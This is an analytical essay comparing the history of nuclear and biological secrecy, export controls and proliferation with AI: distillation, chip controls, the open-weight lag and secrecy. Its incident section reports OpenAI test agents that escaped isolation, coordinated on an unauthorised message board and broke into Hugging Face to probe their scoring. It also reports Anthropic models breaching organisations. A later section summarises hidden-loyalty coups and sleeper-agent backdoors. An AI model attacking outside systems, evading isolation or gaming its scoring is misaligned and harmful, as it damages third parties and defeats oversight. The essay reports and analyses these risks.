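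Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, helped develop a centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release, he had all the tacit knowledge he needed to rebuild it without Soviet documents, which he did at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. Libya, by contrast, bought designs and parts for thousands of centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

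Kemp argues that most countries could build a simple Zippe-type centrifuge, even without foreign parts or advice. Small teams in several countries had done so with ordinary mid-twentieth-century engineering. Export controls can keep the best machines from a country, but cruder ones may be enough to make a bomb. He concludes that governments should worry less about supply and more about why countries want nuclear weapons. His argument is strongest for a country with competent engineers and several years to spare, unlike Libya, which lacked the engineers and eventually lost patience.

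The same reasoning suggests that a ban should work well only when the product requires skills and factories that very few countries have, and when a cruder substitute is of little use.

Mathematics is at the opposite extreme because it needs no factory. Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a secret key, published in 1976, was not the first. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found the same ideas in secret:

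| Step | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Secure messages are possible without a key shared in advance | James Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A practical cipher with a public key | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |

GCHQ did little with its lead of two to six years. The outsiders' work became the basis of secure commerce on the internet, while GCHQ kept its own work secret until 1997. Computer networks had created the same problem for both groups, and the outsiders solved it without any leak from GCHQ.

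### How AI developers lose a lead

An AI developer's methods are knowledge more than equipment, and competitors have learned some of them by reading. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not explain how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published a paper describing its training method. OpenAI's head start in this kind of model had lasted four months. American developers have become more guarded. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind would hold back some of its papers on generative AI for six months.

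Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including tacit knowledge. California, where most American frontier developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In mid-2025 Meta, whose Llama 4 model had disappointed, hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with very large pay offers. Its next flagship model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155 on a capability index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, against 156 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released a month earlier. Meta also had a very large supply of compute, so the new staff do not fully explain the result. Researchers also move between countries. Wu Yonghui, for example, left a senior post at Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance.

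Some people take documents too. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While planning a company in China, he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the systems that run them.

There seems to be no public record of anyone stealing a frontier developer's best model weights. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that spying matters less if AI advances mainly through more compute, because a stolen idea is then worth little without the chips to exploit it. That is probably right for ideas, but stolen weights would give a thief the result of computing that the developer has already paid for. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it.

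A competitor can also copy some of an AI model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones but forbid competitors to distil them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. By April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect such campaigns, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

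The US government made a broader accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also dispute DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the real cost of the data it obtained by distillation.

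Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejected the charge and promised "countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext for containing Chinese AI. It also mentions a claim that the American company Thinking Machines had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for one of its own models. American developers and agencies have an obvious interest in the idea that Chinese success comes from copying. The number of exchanges makes it hard to doubt that distillation took place, but it doesn't measure how much distillation improved the Chinese models.

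Distillation is also hard to stop, because a developer that sells access to its model must show customers what the model writes. Tom's Hardware notes that companies can buy records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

Rivals would soon match even a developer that leaked nothing. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that experimental models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Both solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. The developers hire from the same pool and had read the same papers, so their discoveries were less independent than the ones at GCHQ and Stanford. R1 is also a doubtful case of independent discovery, because the American agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models to train it.

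### Measuring the lag

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and the size of that gap reflects the combined effect of all these leaks. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap is also a rough measure of America's lead over China.

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch's researchers found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 152, which is above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153).

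*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only cyberattack skills. It uses 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and some longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it.

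| Measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which tested GLM-5.3. There is no clear trend in the numbers. General ability fell slightly further behind, while cyber skills caught up on AISI's tests. Epoch AI and AISI also use different tasks.

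The true lag is probably longer than most of these numbers. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. American developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders can't compare them. However, the newsletter Interconnects points out that these evaluations are incomplete because they use simple standard set-ups instead of the coding tools that models have been trained to work with.

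Followers also catch up unevenly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not done so in July and was significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible, since a distilled model can learn only from the answers its teacher model gives, and American developers restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity.

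### Chip controls: withholding a physical input

Nobody can copy a chip by reading about it, which makes compute easier to withhold than ideas. Advanced AI chips also meet the condition that centrifuges fail. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has used this position since 2022, although not very consistently:

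- In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips and of tools for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed as fast as its H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.
- In October 2023 new rules covered the H800 as well. BIS, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says that both sets of rules aim to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20.
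- In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).
- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it.
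- In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20. That summer it agreed to allow sales again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 for a 25 per cent share. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

These rules covered chip shipments, but a Chinese company could still rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He estimated new data-centre capacity in Malaysia at around three gigawatts over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

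BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop this. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain one. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

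The limit for each data centre, or group of linked ones, is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 chip performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

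Whether a limit of 750 chips is generous or strict depends on the model being trained. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800. On 750 similar chips, the same run would take about five months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 150 times as much computing as V3, which would take those chips more than 60 years.

Enforcement will be difficult because a data centre has to find out who really owns its customers, and a buyer might stay under the limit by splitting its demand into smaller contracts at unconnected sites. The law is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill to give it power over such sales.

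Politics may matter more than either problem. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have tried to protect relations with Beijing by delaying action against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump met Xi Jinping on the day the rule took effect, and chip controls remained in dispute, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

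### Do the controls slow China or teach it to manage without?

The best evidence that the controls constrain Chinese companies is how hard those companies work to get around them. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. It also cites a former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they can't legally import. If he is right, the controls have serious gaps, but Chinese developers still prefer American chips to anything they can buy at home.

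DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on chips from Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, but went back to Nvidia after repeated failures. A US official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

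Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about a ninth to a twelfth as much computing to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though its estimates for American models are speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, only two points below GPT-5's score the previous August. This also suggests that a shortage of chips holds a follower back less than one might expect, because the follower can copy methods, distil models and avoid the leader's failed experiments. The shortage is probably a bigger obstacle when a company wants to take the lead or serve millions of customers at once.

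There is also good evidence that the controls encourage substitutes. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, which sent their orders to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He was lobbying against the controls, but a protected market of that size clearly helps Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Germany's chemists had a similar incentive to develop a substitute when the British blockade cut off Chilean nitrate. DeepSeek also found ways to train efficiently on the H800 despite the slow connections between chips, and then published its methods.

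The Chinese government has subsidised its chip industry on a large scale since 2014, however, so it would have wanted domestic chips even without US export controls. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy them sooner. The limits on chipmaking equipment, by contrast, slow China's progress, because Huawei needs better machines to make better chips in large numbers. It is hard to say how long this will last, and Kemp's history of centrifuges suggests that a determined country may not need the best tools.

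Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how soon a lead in AI produces large gains. If a few months' advantage could become decisive before 2030, slowing China now is very valuable, even if it results in a strong Chinese competitor to Nvidia in the 2030s. If Ding is right that the gains come slowly and go to whoever adopts AI most widely, the United States may be giving up a large market to protect a lead that matters little.

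## Does secrecy make a dangerous project safer?

Secrecy and export bans are meant to keep a capability from outsiders, but secrecy can also hide errors from the people who could correct them, such as engineers at another plant, regulators or local doctors. Two Soviet accidents show how much harm this can do.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a military microbiology plant in the city but could not inspect it.

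Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, settled the question by mapping where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the plant to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died along the same line farther south. The strip ran parallel to the wind shortly before the outbreak. At least 66 people died, although the plant had probably released less than a gram of spores.

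Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift had started the machinery without it. He heard this second-hand, and no public inquiry has confirmed it.

The military told nobody what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that local health authorities might have saved more people if they had known the illness was anthrax. Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless the patient quickly gets the right antibiotics. Some victims fell ill weeks after the leak, so a warning on the first day would have left time to protect them.

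The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so it had a strong reason to lie. According to The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab*, officials kept blaming meat or natural causes for the anthrax deaths for ten years. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes that later helped prove how the victims had died. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

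### The flaw in the Chernobyl reactor

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had a flaw that its designers already knew about. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness in the following months. Estimates of later cancer deaths start in the thousands and vary widely.

Operators slow a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a flaw in the rods at Chernobyl. Most of them had a length of graphite below the absorbing section. When a rod was all the way up, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped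 up. The reaction also sped up whenever more of the cooling water turned to steam.

The rods could still shut the reactor down safely if enough of them were already partly inserted. The operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Researchers later found that with only seven, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. On the night of the accident, the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods during a test. The IAEA's advisers aren't certain what started the surge in power, but they think lowering the rods probably contributed decisively.

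The reactor's weaknesses had shown themselves several times before:

| Year | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | An accident at the Leningrad plant released radioactivity | Officials blamed a manufacturing defect and did not tell other plants the real causes |
| 1976 | A government commission called for faster emergency shutdown | Engineers installed a faster system only after Chernobyl |
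| 1983 | Tests at Ignalina and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4 revealed the flaw in the rods | Physicists proposed a new design, but nobody adopted it |
| 1984 | The designers told all plants that they would limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw | The operating rules stayed the same |

The operators at Chernobyl knew about the 15-rod limit. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the limit dated from the Leningrad accident and that staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought it was meant to help them control how power was distributed in the core. The Chernobyl operators broke the limit without knowing that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

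Secrecy explains only part of this. Officials concealed the causes of the Leningrad accident, but the designers did write to the plants about the rods. The IAEA mostly blames poor communication, a weak regulator and a general lack of "safety culture". Many of those responsible apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

The much more open American nuclear industry made a similar mistake. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wanted to warn its other customers, but no warning had gone out by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and about half the core melted.

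The two countries differed more in what they did afterwards. An American public inquiry described the missed warning within months. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed Chernobyl's operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. When foreign analysts tried to reproduce the accident from the data presented there, some could not match the surge in power and looked for another cause. The rod effect seems to have first come up publicly in Western work, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

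### Kantrowitz's case for openness

In *The Weapon of Openness*, Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineer at Dartmouth College and former head of a research company, argues that in a long peacetime rivalry a democracy gains more from publishing its technical work than its adversaries gain from reading it. He accepts secrecy in war and for information such as submarine positions. He took the title phrase from the physicist Niels Bohr.

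He distinguishes between ordinary errors, which anyone can correct without embarrassing a powerful person, and "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political battle that the stronger side wins. Secrecy also hinders new ideas, because an inventor whose superiors aren't interested usually has to win support outside the organisation.

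Kantrowitz also thinks that secrecy corrupts. People learn that they can use it to hide failures and get ahead, and the habit spreads. But that takes time, so a new organisation set up in an emergency may keep secrets for a few years without much harm.

His remedy was to fund open research alongside secret programmes, with no contact between the two. He wanted this for President Reagan's planned missile defence, which critics thought an enemy could defeat with decoys. Open research on decoys could have shown whether the critics were right without revealing the military's designs.

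The Manhattan Project, the obvious counterexample, was secret and succeeded, but its secrecy put workers in danger. The project fits Kantrowitz's exception for new wartime organisations. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* that staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know that uranium dissolved in water could start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than a bomb needs. The army resisted telling them, but Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, insisted, and Feynman went to explain the danger.

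Peacetime successes are harder for Kantrowitz to explain. Lockheed's secret aircraft division, the Skunk Works, was founded in 1943 and was still producing remarkable aircraft decades later. It first flew the F-117 stealth fighter in 1981, seven years before the government admitted the plane existed. However, its engineers had used a method for calculating radar reflections that a Soviet physicist had published openly in 1962. The NSA also knew by the mid-1970s of a powerful attack on ciphers that academics published only around 1990, and it helped make the DES cipher resistant to that attack. But an outsider, Matt Blaze, found the flaw in the NSA's Clipper chip.

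The US Navy's nuclear submarines are a better test of whether secrecy affects safety. Their reactor designs are secret, yet the navy reports no reactor accident since the first submarine went to sea in 1955. The Soviet navy was also secretive, but it had several fatal reactor accidents. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the American programme for three decades, required captains and contractors to report problems to him often and directly, and civilian experts outside the navy reviewed the designs.

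Secrecy from the public seems compatible with safety if people inside the project can find errors and someone has the authority to make others fix them. People in the Soviet nuclear industry found errors, but the regulator was not independent of the ministries that built the plants. Public criticism matters most when the person with the authority to order a fix is the one resisting it.

### Sharing safety devices with a rival

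An accident with a rival's nuclear weapon could start a war, so a state has some reason to help its enemies handle their weapons safely. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) examines when the United States did so. One of the main devices it discusses is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being used without the right code.

In the 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union about these locks, and in the 1990s the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear materials. But it refused to share the locks with China that decade or with Pakistan after 2001, though it gave Pakistan other help with nuclear security.

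Ding attributes this to differences in the complexity of safety technology. The early locks were fairly simple, and a rival that knew the idea could work out the rest. Later locks were built deep into the weapon's electronics. To explain how to install one, American engineers might have to discuss how their own warheads arm and fire, and they would need to learn the same about the rival's. The recipient would also have to trust that the device contained no hidden switch to disable its weapons. Ding thinks such exchanges need scientists who have already built trust by working together. American and Russian weapons scientists had built that trust by the mid-1990s, while similar contacts with China collapsed amid accusations of spying.

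Politics could also explain much of this pattern. Russia in the 1990s was weak and fairly friendly, and American officials worried that helping Pakistan would conflict with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the complexity of a safety device helps explain why a state might share the idea for it and still refuse to help build it.

AI developers, too, can share warnings more easily than safety methods, because a technique that makes a model more obedient could also make a rival's model more useful.

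### Who reported the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

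OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs the same day. In a brief independent investigation, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could not have learned this from the break-in alone. It matters to other developers because a test that gives agents a reason to investigate its scoring could lead to a similar attack elsewhere.

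Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September. These disclosures and OpenAI's pauses in training suggest that frontier developers were willing to admit serious errors. But the victims of a break-in may go public anyway, so the disclosures are weak evidence that developers would admit errors that harm nobody outside the company.

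Hugging Face raised the alarm itself. Australia learned late, and from others, about an incident involving the online portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Until the owner of a system learns of a break-in, it may not know to look for damage or warn its users.

A legal deadline for telling victims would help, but the law would also need to require developers to monitor their agents. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach of personal data to report it to the regulator. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's time limit would have started on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A developer that monitored its agents poorly would notice an attack later and so have longer to report it.

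### Could insiders use secret AI to seize power?

Secrecy can also hide deliberate abuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country, even a democracy. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check.

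They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI loyal to him or her personally. Someone at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army and civil service later adopt, much as Cotra fears. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

The argument that AI could enable a coup depends on AI matching or surpassing the best human experts in the skills a coup requires. The AI must also be obedient, and a few people must be able to direct it without others noticing or stopping them. Secrecy makes this last condition easier to meet, because a board or parliament can't object to the use of a system it doesn't know about.

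Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose remedies for each danger:

- Developers should train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order.
- Independent experts should inspect models for hidden loyalties, and developers should protect the training process from tampering by their own staff.
- Developers should tell outsiders what their best systems can do and how they use them, and should give several independent institutions access to powerful capabilities.
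- Governments should not let any one person control a large share of their military AI.

Most of this is compatible with keeping model weights secret. The main conflict is over access, because each additional institution that can use a powerful hacking tool might leak or misuse it. A description of a capability can also help others reproduce it, as with research on dangerous viruses.

Detecting hidden loyalties may be the least reliable remedy. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when the prompt contained a trigger, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Inspectors who don't know the trigger may see nothing wrong.

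The argument is weakest in its step from superior AI to control of armed force. A group whose AI was the best strategist and hacker in the country would still face an army of humans, at least until machines had replaced many of them. Replacing them would probably take years and be hard to hide. The hidden-loyalty route avoids this problem because the government itself would put the compromised AI into its army, but it also gives inspectors more time to find the loyalty.

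Exclusive access is also unlikely while several developers remain within months of one another. If one pulled far ahead, or a government merged them into a single secret project, no rival with comparable AI would be left to expose or resist the insiders.

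## Is the world safer when many have access?

There are two security arguments for spreading a powerful technology widely. The first is that no single holder can dominate the rest. A few insiders with secret AI would be less dangerous if other people had AI that was nearly as good. The second is that people can prepare better for an attack if they can study the weapon. A bank can't test its computers against a hacking tool that only its attackers have.

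Opponents of wide access argue that every additional holder might misuse the technology or have an accident. They also argue that sharing shortens the leader's lead, which leaves less time to be careful.

The number of holders matters a great deal if each one carries a fixed risk. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others. With N holders, the chance of at least one disaster is:

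1 − 0.99^N

If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 9 per cent for nine holders and 26 per cent for thirty. Supporters of sharing would reply that the risk isn't fixed, because each holder behaves better once others can retaliate or defend themselves. But for nine holders to be as safe as one, each holder's risk would have to fall to about a ninth of 1 per cent.

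### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share the peaceful uses of atomic energy with the rest of the world. Under the resulting Atoms for Peace programme, the United States trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors to dozens of countries. The recipients promised not to use this help for weapons.

Canada gave India a research reactor called CIRUS under an aid plan, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. CIRUS started up near Bombay in 1960. India then built a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS. India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, so it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". No international inspectors had monitored the reactor. Canada then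 ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main supplier countries began to agree on common export rules.

### Does nuclear assistance spread the bomb?

India may be part of a wider pattern, even though most countries that received reactors never built a bomb. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk.

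Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a narrower category, "sensitive" assistance. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* gives his definition: transfers by a state of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or the facilities that produce such material. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them had received this kind of help:

- France built Israel a reactor and a plutonium plant and gave it a weapon design.
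- The Soviet Union sent China key parts for its enrichment and plutonium plants between 1958 and 1960.
- China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design in the 1980s.

Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear help, but both refused, and Egypt never built a bomb. In Kroenig's statistical analysis, states that received such help were also more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

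One difficulty is that suppliers choose whom to help. Kroenig's other research finds that states tend to give sensitive assistance to countries with which they share an enemy, and a country with a dangerous enemy already has a reason to want the bomb. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it. Still, a country that receives a working plutonium plant clearly has less left to do to build a bomb.

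In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about nuclear power. (Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to further holders.) He counts 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors and never pursued nuclear weapons. He also uses yearly data on each country from 1954 to 2000 to compare the chance that a country starts a weapons programme in a given year with and without a nuclear energy programme.

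| Situation | Observations | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% |

The apparent support for Fuhrmann in the last two rows rests on only four weapons programmes (0.51 per cent of 780). One of the four is Iran, which had stopped work on its reactor by the time it began to pursue weapons. Without Iran, the link is no longer close to statistical significance. After accounting for wealth and industry, Miller estimates that an energy programme raises the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. A basic industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven.

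Energy programmes also made little difference to whether countries succeeded in getting nuclear weapons. Of the countries that have pursued them since 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. Counting North Korea as having an energy programme changes these figures to five of ten and two of seven. With so few cases, Miller can show that the evidence for a strong link is poor, but he can't rule out a modest one.

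He suggests two reasons why the link is weak. An energy programme attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect. It also gives a country more to lose from sanctions. At the time he wrote, 31 countries were generating nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Israel, Iraq and North Korea hid their main weapons facilities and had no energy programme to lose.

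The three studies count different things, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller leaves out research reactors such as CIRUS. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Selling a country power stations seems much less dangerous than giving it the means to make bomb material, provided the supplier controls the fuel, sends inspectors and keeps enforcing its terms. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in a 2026 report that the United States and its partners have been relatively successful at preventing proliferation, but it sees new reasons to doubt that this will last.

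### Would more nuclear states make war less likely?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might be good. He argued in 1981 that states fight when they expect to win with bearable losses, and that nuclear weapons make the likely losses obvious to everyone. Since even a small arsenal can deter an attack, weak states could hold off strong ones.

Scott Sagan of Stanford replied to Kenneth Waltz in their 1995 book that armed forces, rather than perfectly rational states, look after nuclear weapons. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it grows stronger. They may neglect to protect their own weapons from a first strike, and their routines produce accidents.

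One of his examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

Both men can find support in South Asia. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and have not fought a full-scale war since. But in 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil and started a war that killed at least a thousand people. In May 2025 the two countries fired missiles and drones at each other for four days. Nuclear weapons did not prevent these conflicts but may have kept them small.

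The longer record can't settle the argument either. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but even if the risk of such use had been 3.6 per cent every year, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of 81 years without it.

Waltz's argument also works only if holders want to survive and others can identify and punish them. Governments usually meet these conditions, but an unknown person with a dangerous virus may not, so it matters even more who can learn how to make one.

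### The bird flu papers

By the end of 2011, laboratories had confirmed almost 600 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, and more than half of those patients had died. The virus did not spread easily between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people.

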